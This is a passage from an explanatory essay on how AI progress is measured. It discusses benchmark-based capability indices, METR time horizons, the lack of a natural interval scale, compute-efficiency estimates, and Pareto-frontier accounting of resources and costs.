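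The time horizon was meant to stay useful after models had mastered individual benchmarks, but its task suite can also become too easy. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and no task in the original suite takes a person more than 30 hours. Once a model can do most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of results and on the assumption that the curve of success rate against task length keeps its shape beyond them. In his 2026 essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes, about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, and warns that the margins of error grow very quickly in this range.

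Adding longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but the new tasks would need their own human completion times. If the people who supplied those times were faster or slower than the earlier group, the scale would change where the new tasks began.

### Two charts of the same progress

The index and the time horizon order models in much the same way. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between C and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models for which METR had published horizons, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. Most individual benchmarks predicted the horizon less well. Among the 18 with enough data, the median R² was 0.62, and the few that did better than the index each had at most 13 models to compare.

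The fitted relationship, with the horizon in minutes, is

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

The formula gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. Because C is in the exponent, each one-unit increase in the index multiplies the horizon by 40. At the rate the researchers estimated for the leading models, 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year and doubles roughly every four months. A straight line on Epoch's chart and a steep exponential on METR's can therefore show the same improvement in the same models.

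A small example shows how much the choice of axis matters. Suppose a developer releases three models at equal intervals, and they score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The table gives each result on three scales.

| Model | Score | Gain in points | Logistic scale | Gain in units | Odds of success | Gain in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | – | 0 | – | 1.0 | – |
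| Second | 73% | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Third | 88% | 15 | 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 4.7 |

Progress is slowing when measured by raw score, steady on the logistic scale that the ECI uses, and accelerating when measured in odds. The time horizon behaves like the odds because METR treats the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability and then reports the horizon itself. The three columns contain the same information, so further testing on this benchmark could not show which of them is proportional to capability.

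### The case against any axis

Lewis, who wrote his essay while a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, concludes from cases like this that capability has no good y-axis. Claims about the speed of progress need an interval scale, and he argues that neither measure provides one, though for different reasons.

The index's intervals depend on the logistic curve. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. A different curve would give different distances. As a check, Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. As Lewis points out, the two versions fit the data almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868, so the data can't show which curve is right.

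This objection has a limited effect on the broad picture, as Lewis himself accepts. Most plausible curves are close to straight in the middle, and a large collection of benchmarks usually includes some on which a given model gets a middling score. Changing the curve would alter the gap between two similar models more than the general shape of the trend. He also notes that evidence can sometimes guide the choice of curve. Chess organisations once assumed that players' performances followed a normal distribution, but switched to the logistic curve because it better predicted how often weak players beat strong ones. In principle, AI results could settle which curve to use in the same way, but scores near 0% and 100%, where the curves differ most, are too noisy.

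A more serious difficulty is that the calculation uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark, and only the position and slope can vary. On a test with a slope of 1, rising from 27% to 50% then takes as much extra capability as rising from 88% to 95%. But some real benchmarks have a block of easy questions and a block of very hard ones, so scores rise, stall and rise again. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the data would still determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

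One result suggests that these distances don't measure what people mean by progress. The method made the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users had been more impressed by the earlier one. Ho and colleagues suggested that people had grown used to frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the data on older models were too sparse. Lewis argues that the intervals come from the assumptions, so there is no reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions. All three explanations are plausible, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

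Lewis also considers the case where every benchmark has the same slope. One unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a right answer by the same amount on every test, just as a lead of 100 points in chess ratings gives about a 64% chance of winning at any level of play. That would be a real interval scale, but it would measure success at answering benchmark questions. Being good at chess is almost the same as winning games, but being good at mathematics is less closely tied to answering test questions, which is the problem of construct validity again.

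### Tests that follow the models

The benchmarks also change with the models they measure. Test designers want questions that are hard but not impossible for current models. Kwa and colleagues cite HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers filtered out questions that the best models of the time could answer. Epoch also prioritizes benchmarks that models have not yet saturated.

This could distort a trend. Suppose that AI progress is slowing but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last. Small improvements would still produce large rises in score, so a chart of those scores would not show the slowdown. The slope α is supposed to correct for this, since a narrow benchmark gets a steep slope and each point on it represents a smaller gain in ability. But the calculation can estimate the slopes correctly only if all the benchmarks share the same shape of curve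 and enough models have been tested on both the old and the new benchmarks. With only a fifth of the possible scores available, the second condition is also hard to meet.

Schools face a version of this problem when they put tests for different age groups on one scale to follow children's progress. Depending on the statistical method, children's learning can appear to speed up or slow down as they get older, and little outside evidence shows which method is right. Those tests may have hundreds of questions and be taken by thousands of pupils, whereas the index treats each benchmark as a single question and includes around 200 models.

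### Is a task twice as long twice as hard?

The time horizon seems to avoid these problems because minutes form a ratio scale, but a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable.

Lewis argues that it probably isn't, because the time people need rises exponentially as a task becomes harder for them. A child who has not memorised the times tables may need a minute for a sum that an adult answers at once. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to solve a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an afternoon. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions support this, often using models in which each step up in difficulty multiplies the time needed by a constant factor and each step up in ability divides it by one. If that holds for METR's tasks, a model whose ability improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon,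 and the exponential growth comes from how the time people need rises with difficulty rather than from AI.

He also argues that it would be absurd to treat capability as proportional to the time horizon. The 426 minutes gained between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would then be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which amounts to 293 minutes. The example shows that the horizon is a poor match for what people ordinarily mean by capability. It doesn't reveal an error in METR's measurements, because anything that more than doubles between two releases, including a company's revenue, would give the same result.

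METR's results show that a task's length depends on who does it. On a small set of tasks from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If one group were always ten times slower, every model's horizon would be ten times longer and the doubling time would stay the same. But the ratio may not be constant. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's tasks. They suggest this may be because SWE-bench's times are estimates for engineers who already know the code, and these engineers have the greatest advantage over contractors on the easier tasks. If so, timing different people can change the measured pace of AI progress by about a factor of two.

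### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

These arguments matter most for the claim that AI progress sped up in 2024. To test for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of the leading models and found that the fit was best when the lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast.

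Epoch argues that this should be taken seriously because other evidence agrees. METR's paper had also found signs of a change in 2024, with the doubling time of the horizon falling from about seven months to four, a speed-up of 1.75 times. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a plausible cause. Developers began to release them later in 2024, and every model that advanced the index's frontier in the following year was a reasoning model. The estimated break comes several months before these models appeared, but a date estimated this way could easily be off by a few months. Epoch later found an acceleration on three of the four measures it examined.

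The statistical test is weak. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data in which progress never changed pace, it detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. In the real data, the speed-up was just under the twofold threshold they had set for a detection. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. Epoch AI also notes that the test assumes a sudden change on one date, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

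Lewis offers another explanation for the agreement between the two measures. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, at about the same time as the trend changed, and most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. If a general index starts to include more tests of what the newest models do best, those models will rise faster on it even if their overall rate of improvement hasn't changed. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes that were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, or twice as steep when he removed a statistical adjustment that pulls the estimates together.

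METR's suite similarly joins short tasks to longer ones. Single-step tasks account for about a quarter of the total score, and longer tasks account for most of the rest. A longer task is roughly a chain of short steps that all have to succeed, so a small difference in reliability at each step has a large effect on the final result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step chain about 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about 60% of the time. Steady improvement would therefore raise scores faster once models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones, and Lewis finds that METR's trend bends at about that point.

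He also describes an odd result that fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few of the short tasks, and changing those failures to passes in the data lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. This happens because METR fits one curve to all the tasks, and failures on very short ones make that curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A single curve evidently doesn't describe both kinds of task well.

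None of this proves that the acceleration was an artefact. Lewis acknowledges that the slopes would also be steeper if the new benchmarks really did separate models more sharply and the index corrected for this properly. He did not recalculate the index with only older or only newer benchmarks, because the remaining data would have been too sparse to show a change of pace even if there had been one. METR had found that the trend for 2023 to 2025, measured without the single-step tasks, was about 20% faster than the full trend since 2019. Kwa and colleagues treated the two trends as consistent, while Lewis sees the difference as a sign that the longer tasks separate models more sharply. We can't tell from this comparison which reading is right, because both the tasks and the period changed.

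There is fairly good evidence that measured scores rose faster after early 2024, since the pattern appears in two datasets with different tasks. The evidence that capability itself rose faster is much weaker, because both datasets relied increasingly on harder reasoning tests around the same time. Better evidence would come from testing models from well before and well after 2024 on the same fixed set of tasks, difficult enough to leave room for improvement. Claims of a further acceleration since October 2025 have the same problem when they rely on combined benchmark scores.

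### The example of the thermometer

Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. People could tell that one thing was hotter than another long before they could say by how much. Early thermometers measured how far a liquid expanded, and like benchmarks, they worked only over a limited range, since mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures that people wanted to measure. Even when a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one were marked with the same two fixed points, they gave slightly different readings in between because neither liquid expands perfectly evenly.

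Epoch also fixes two points on the ECI by convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Another index could give those models the same scores but put a third at 138 where Epoch puts it at 142, and no one could tell from the numbers which was right.

Physicists eventually solved this problem for temperature by improving their instruments and theories together until they had a scale that did not depend on any particular liquid. Lewis cites the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of this work, *Inventing Temperature*, and thinks the same could happen for AI. In some ways the conditions are favourable. Researchers can test a model thousands of times, reset it between attempts, and disable parts of it to see what changes. Models' error in predicting text also falls very regularly as training compute grows, and a theory might start from a law of this kind.

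But mercury and alcohol thermometers give only slightly different readings, whereas progress looks like a straight line on the ECI and an exponential on the time horizon. Thermometers can be checked against fixed points, such as the boiling point of water at a given pressure, but AI has few such points outside the tests themselves. People also don't agree well enough about what counts as a large advance to tell a good scale from a bad one. For now, there is no theory of capability on which to base a choice between the columns of the three-model table. Lewis regards economic measures as the least bad summary in the meantime, because a sum of money at least has a clear meaning.

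### What doesn't depend on the scale

Some claims remain true under any change of scale that preserves order. In the three-model example, the third model is ahead of the second, and the second was the first to reach the 73% level, whether we use scores, logistic units or odds. Claims about delay also hold on every such scale, because the gap is measured in time rather than capability. If one company's model reaches a given level in March and a rival has no model at that level until September, the rival is six months behind.

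Suppose the leading models took twelve months to get from one level to a second, and six months to get from the second to a third. Those durations are correct on any scale, but they show an acceleration only if the two steps were the same size.

Even if a scale preserves order, changing the tests can change the ranking. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra swap places between Epoch's overall index and its software engineering version. In late 2025, the ten leading models were within about 0.2 units of each other on Ho and colleagues' scale, which is less than half a year's progress at the usual rate. A modest change in the mix of benchmarks could have reordered them.

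Besides ranking models, we can sometimes compare the sizes of the gaps between them. Most people would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in democracy than Iceland and the United States do, even though democracy has no natural unit. Similarly, GPT-2 and GPT-5 are clearly further apart than GPT-5 and its next minor update. This works when the gaps are very unequal, but not for deciding whether this year's gain was 1.5 times last year's.

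Epoch AI also publishes a chart that converts an ECI value back into the score a model should get on each benchmark. Renumbering the whole scale would not change these predictions. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking particular milestones instead of combining them into one number, and putting samples of two models' work side by side to show how much better one is. Readers can then judge the size of the difference for themselves, though they may disagree with each other.

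## Progress as less computing for the same result

Measures of capability are hard to interpret because nobody knows whether two gains in ability are the same size. Measures of efficiency avoid this problem by holding performance fixed and measuring the computing needed to reach it. If one model needed 1,000 units of training compute to reach a certain test score in 2020 and another needed 100 units to reach the same score in 2022, training to that score became ten times as efficient.

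Researchers call this ratio a compute-equivalent gain. For a given level of performance,

compute-equivalent gain = computing the old method needs / computing the new method needs.

A "method" here means everything about training except the amount of computing. It includes the design of the network, the training procedure and, in many studies, the data. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by its method's gain over a reference method. In the example, training with 100 units of compute and the 2022 method gives the same effective compute as training with 1,000 units and the 2020 method.

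This definition excludes falling prices and faster implementations of the same arithmetic, because neither changes the number of operations. But the measured progress can differ by a factor of ten or more depending on which performance is held fixed.

### Estimates from 2020 to 2025

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They rebuilt 15 well-known models and measured how much computing it took to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. They also cautioned, as had an earlier survey of progress in chess, Go and other areas of computing, that such estimates may be too high because people tend to notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

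In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a 2022 Epoch AI study, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu returned to image recognition. They fitted a statistical model to results at many levels of accuracy, rather than just one, and estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level halved every nine months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting text:

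loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain even with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D by a constant percentage every year. Because training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add up to a growth rate for effective compute. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold reduction each year.

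Two estimates from late 2025 are higher. One comes from the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, also led by Anson Ho. Ho and colleagues assumed there that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b,

where b stands for the quality of the method. To match a yearly improvement Δb without a better method, a developer would have to raise log F by Δb/k, which multiplies the computing by e^(Δb/k). The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since Meta trained several sizes of each generation in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving was e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

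The other estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of capability with the least training compute. Along that line, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

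| Year of study | Performance held fixed | Yearly saving in computing | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold | – |
| 2022 | Image recognition at many levels | 2.5-fold | – |
| 2024 | Error in predicting text | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| 2025 | A narrow band of benchmark scores | 16- to 60-fold | – |

The range for the 2024 study is a later recalculation with updated data, listed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In that essay, Ho guesses that the true figure is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold, but he cautions that his guess isn't firm.

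### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread arises because few developers publish their training compute, so a trend line through the most efficient models may rest on a handful of points. In an extreme case given by Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

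The formula in the 2025 paper is also very sensitive to k, because k appears in an exponent. The average across the Llama generations gives sixfold a year, but Llama 2 alone (k = 0.20) gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 (k = 0.12) gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out.

The 2024 study has a different weakness. It treated all developers as having equally good methods at any one time, but the developers with the most computing may also have the best methods. The calculation can then attribute the effect of better methods to more computing, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the published one. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

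The studies also measure different things. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. MIRI's estimate includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. A LessWrong commenter on MIRI's post thought the estimate was too high because later models are more likely to have been tuned to benchmarks and to have had reasoning training. MIRI's author accepted that these were important limitations but questioned the one about reasoning training, since such training is itself a better method. However, reasoning models use more computing to answer each question, which a count of training compute leaves out.

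Catching up can also take much less computing than leading. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute, a saving of more than thirtyfold if the computing that went into the larger model is excluded. Distillation helps a second developer reach a known level of performance but doesn't help the first one go further, so catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier.

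*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is the 2024 study of text prediction, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is inferred from falling prices. Their agreement may be misleading because they don't all measure the same quantity.

### The same performance on which test?

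A method can save a lot of computing on one test and none on another. Ho's essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* gives the example of context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Models' error in predicting text fell fairly steadily, but context lengths grew slowly until around 2022 and then shot up, so progress can look like a steady trend or a sudden breakthrough depending on the measure.

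The choice of test matters most when the training data change. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge expects Llama 2 to be better at predicting obscure forum posts from 2008 and the internet spam of different periods. These skills aren't tested because nobody wants them, but on a test that included them, years of apparent progress might shrink or disappear.

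Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) separates the effects of better data and better model designs. They took a public model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 operations. They then compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Over the six years, better data reduced the computing needed for the same result by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

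One of the newer data collections, the Pile, did worse than the 2019 one. It includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. On a coding test, the Pile might have done better than the 2019 collection.

Changing the data and the design together cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the whole period. Multiplying their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, which is about three times too high. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores, but the gains in computing evidently don't combine so neatly.

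### Which level of performance?

Even on a single test, the saving in computing depends on which score researchers choose to match. An early method may need only moderately more computing to reach an easy score, which makes later methods look like a small improvement. But it may need enormously more to reach a hard score, or never reach it, which makes better methods seem to explain almost all of the progress. In Erdil and Besiroglu's data on image recognition, changing the target score could change the halving time by a factor of ten.

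Their statistical model fits all the performance levels at once, so it doesn't require picking a target. It does require an assumption about how performance depends on computing, and assuming that the saving is the same at every level largely rules out in advance finding that it depends on the target.

The computing a new method saves can depend on how much computing is used. Suppose that training with C units of computing leaves an error of C^(−0.05) with an old method and C^(−0.06) with a new one. With 10^6 units, the old method has an error of 10^(−0.3), or about 0.50. The new method reaches that error with 10^5 units, a saving of a factor of 10. With 10^12 units, the old method has an error of about 0.25, which the new method reaches with 10^10, so the saving grows to a factor of 100 even though neither method has changed.

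Comparing how much computing each method needs to reach the same error gives another answer. With 10^12 units, the new method reaches an error of 10^(−0.72), or about 0.19. The old method would need 10^14.4 units, about 250 times as many, to match that.

| Computing available | New method matches old with | Old method matches new with |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10 times less | 16 times more |
| 10^9 | 32 times less | 63 times more |
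| 10^12 | 100 times less | 250 times more |

Every figure in the table is a correct comparison of the same two methods. At 10^12 units, the two directions give different savings because one compares the methods at an error of 0.25 and the other at 0.19. If both methods had the same exponent, their lines would be parallel on a chart with logarithmic axes, and one number would describe the saving at every level and in both directions.

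In this example, the measured gain can also keep growing without new ideas. Suppose a developer adopts the new method once and then increases its computing tenfold every year. Its gain over the old method, measured as in the last column, rises by 58% a year. An outsider who saw only the results might conclude that the developer kept making discoveries.

### Testing old and new methods

In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues could not determine whether real methods behave like this. They also tried versions of their formula in which the exponents could change, and these predicted the data almost as well as the version with a constant yearly saving.

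In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments that in effect retested a decade of published improvements. They compared the transformer, the network design that most language models have used since its introduction in 2017, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced.

The researchers began with a small modern transformer, reverted one component at a time to an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes since 2017 had saved little. A newer activation function, the simple formula that each unit of the network applies to its input, made training 17% more efficient, and the choice of schedule for adjusting the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%. But moving a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range raised efficiency by 87%, which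 cuts the computing needed by almost half.

The savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual results for four components predicted a 3.55-fold gain, but reverting all four at once showed only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines alone had improved.

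Next, they trained both designs at many sizes. The loss, minus the error that no model can remove, scaled as computing to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The gap between these exponents is wider than in the two-method example, so the saving in computing grows faster with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. By contrast, a transformer with the four older components had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, so the later refinements helped by about the same factor at every size.

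A second scale-dependent change was in how to divide computing between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this correction made little difference at the scales Kaplan had tested but a growing difference at larger scales.

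They then extended these trends to the amount of computing that developers used in 2023. At that level, the move from LSTMs to transformers cut the computing needed for the same result 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total reduction of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The first two changes, whose effects depend on how much computing is used, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For someone training with only 10^16 operations, the total might be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

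The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend by about five powers of ten. When the researchers varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way and kept the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. Better settings might also improve the LSTM. Researchers long thought that one older training procedure was much worse for transformers, until careful tuning removed most of the difference.

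Experiments this small may also misjudge data. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets, while Patel and Han found that data mattered most. Both could be right at the scale they tested, since one study measured error in predicting text and the other measured test scores. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent designs.

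### One history, several yearly rates

If savings depend on scale, the yearly rate of efficiency gains depends on how fast developers increase the computing they use. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) shows this with figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, some of which they have since lowered. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for a developer who kept up with the largest training runs. It doubled about every 13 months for a developer who stayed at 10^18 operations, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

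The rate also depends on the method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at twofold, with zero growth, when measured against ordinary transformers.

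Progress relative to ordinary transformers comes out as zero because they assume that a mixture of experts always reduces computing by the same factor of two. Forethought cites two studies that found larger savings, 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other, and in both the saving grew with the amount of computing. If these studies are right, progress relative to ordinary transformers would also be positive, but the rate would still differ from the one measured against LSTMs.

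Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation. Suppose a loaf of bread rises from £1 to £2 while a computer falls from £1,000 to £500. In the first year, a household buys 1,000 loaves and one computer, which cost £2,000 then and £2,500 later. Measured by those purchases, prices rose 25%. In the later year, the household buys 500 loaves and three computers for £2,500, which would have cost £3,500 at the old prices. Measured by these purchases, prices fell 29%.

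Both calculations are right, but they measure different things because one uses old results as its base and the other uses new results. Calculating how little computing new methods need to match old results is like pricing an old shopping basket at today's prices. Calculating how much computing old methods would need to match new results is like pricing today's basket at old prices. This second calculation is sometimes impossible, because an old method may be unable to reach today's performance with any amount of computing, just as old shops didn't sell some of today's goods.

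Statisticians often deal with this by comparing each year only with the one before and multiplying the results. For AI, this approach would count the saving from transformers once, at the scale of 2017, where Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold. The saving grew to several hundredfold by 2023, but the approach would attribute that growth to computing instead of better methods. The growth needed both, so any division of credit between them is partly a convention.

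### Why effective compute is still useful

Forecasters use effective compute to combine better methods and more computing in one number. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do. According to its documentation, this simplification reduces progress in methods to a single dimension and ignores how the computing saved by better methods varies with scale.

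The error may be tolerable over a limited range. In the two-method example, a forecaster who measured a 100-fold saving at 10^12 units and treated it as constant would be wrong at 10^13, where the true saving is 147-fold, but would still get the order of magnitude right. At 10^6 units, the same assumption would be wrong by a factor of ten.

A forecaster also doesn't need to know why efficiency improved if the causes are likely to continue together. A trend measured at the frontier already includes the savings that come with scale. If developers keep increasing their computing at the usual rate, that trend may be a reasonable guide to the next year or two, even if calling it "algorithmic" overstates the role of better methods.

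The assumption matters much more in forecasts where training compute stops growing while research continues. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual formula, capability as methods multiplied by computing, is wrong for such forecasts because past improvements in methods helped more at large scales. It considers an extreme alternative in which better methods raise capability only as long as there is enough computing to exploit them. The paper treats the scale dependence of past progress as conclusively shown, but Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolations are not strong enough evidence for that.

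Forethought also suggests that past rates could be too low as easily as too high. If larger scales make new kinds of improvement possible, research at today's scale might find savings that did not exist at smaller scales. The relevant number for such a forecast is the rate of improvement at a fixed, large amount of computing. Forethought's 13-month doubling time is the closest estimate, but it applies to training runs of 10^18 operations, about ten thousand times smaller than the 2023 budgets in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation.

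## Weighing gains against losses and costs

Computing is only one of the resources an AI system uses. A new method might halve the computing needed for a result and still not be worthwhile if it takes ten times as much data or an extra year of expert work. In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) proposed counting eight resources alongside performance: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human effort such as labelling and oversight, computing, network facilities and development time.

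They count a new system as an advance if it extends the Pareto frontier. A system is on this frontier if no other system is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. This test doesn't require anyone to decide how much computing a percentage point of accuracy is worth, but somebody has to want the gain. They also give credit to methods just short of the frontier that make it easier to trade one resource for another, or that differ so much from the dominant approach that they might overtake it later.

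The total cost of a system also depends on how many people use it. Some early speech recognition programs needed hours of customisation for each user, while later ones needed none. Suppose one program costs $1 million to develop and $50 to adapt to each user, and another costs $3 million to develop and $10 to adapt to each user. The second is cheaper overall once there are more than 50,000 users, although it looks worse if we count only development costs.

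### Two case studies

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried their approach on five DeepMind programs that play Go, comparing playing strength, computing and human input. They measured human input by the rating of the players a program had learned from, so a program that learned only by playing itself needed none. AlphaGo Zero, which learned this way, played better than the earlier AlphaGo Fan and used less computing, so AlphaGo Fan was no longer on the frontier. The only programs on the frontier were AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

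AlphaZero was not on the frontier either. The researchers still call it a breakthrough because it could also play chess and shogi, but generality was not one of their three dimensions. Adding generality would put AlphaZero on the frontier, so the result depends on which dimensions we count.

Their other case study compared about 20 programs that learned to play Atari video games. The frontier for score and computing included both REACTOR, one of the newest programs, and Best Linear, one of the earliest. Researchers at first paid little attention to computing but later became more concerned with efficiency. Many of the original papers didn't report how much computing the programs used, so Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had to make rough estimates.

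Counting more dimensions also makes it easier for a system to qualify as an advance. Suppose 20 systems differ at random and the dimensions are independent. On average, about four systems will be on the frontier if we count two dimensions, seven if we count three, and 19 if we count performance and all eight resources. Real dimensions are related, so the numbers would differ, but counting them all could still class nearly every new system as progress.

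The frontier cannot move backwards as long as older systems remain available. But users can lose a system they depended on. Cheap providers sometimes stop offering an old model, and its remaining users then have to pay more.

### Three systems and one number

Suppose system A solves 80% of tasks at $1 per attempt, B solves 85% at $5, and C solves 80% at $0.50. C is better than A because it solves as many tasks for half the money. B and C are both on the frontier, and choosing between them depends on how much a solved task is worth.

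If a solved task is worth *v* dollars, the net value of an attempt is

chance of success × *v* − cost.

On 100 tasks, B solves five more than A and costs $400 more, so B is better than A only for a user who values a solved task above $80. B also solves five more tasks than C but costs $450 more, which raises the threshold to $90.

| System | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task | Net value if *v* = $10 | Net value if *v* = $100 |
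|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $7.00 | $79.00 |
| B | 85% | $5.00 | $5.88 | $3.50 | $80.00 |
| C | 80% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $7.50 | $79.50 |

B is the best choice for a user with valuable tasks, even though it has by far the highest cost per solved task. If a failure also causes a loss, the threshold applies to the value of a success plus that loss. A hospital and a student could therefore rank the same systems differently without disagreeing about any measurement.

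A user who can recognise failures can also try C on every task and use B only on the tasks C fails. For 100 tasks, this costs $50 for C plus 20 × $5 for B, or $150 in total. It solves at least as many tasks as B alone, which would cost $500. The combination extends the frontier without a new model.

Any single measure of progress therefore needs weights that somebody has to choose. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that a large technology company may gain a lot from a small speed-up that takes much more computing, while a startup may gain almost nothing. Market prices can supply the weights for things that people buy and sell, such as computing and labour, if buyers know what they are getting and the effects on everyone else are small. Automated call centres don't meet the last condition, because they save companies wages but take up customers' time and try their patience. They can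 therefore raise profits without being a Pareto improvement.

### The price of light

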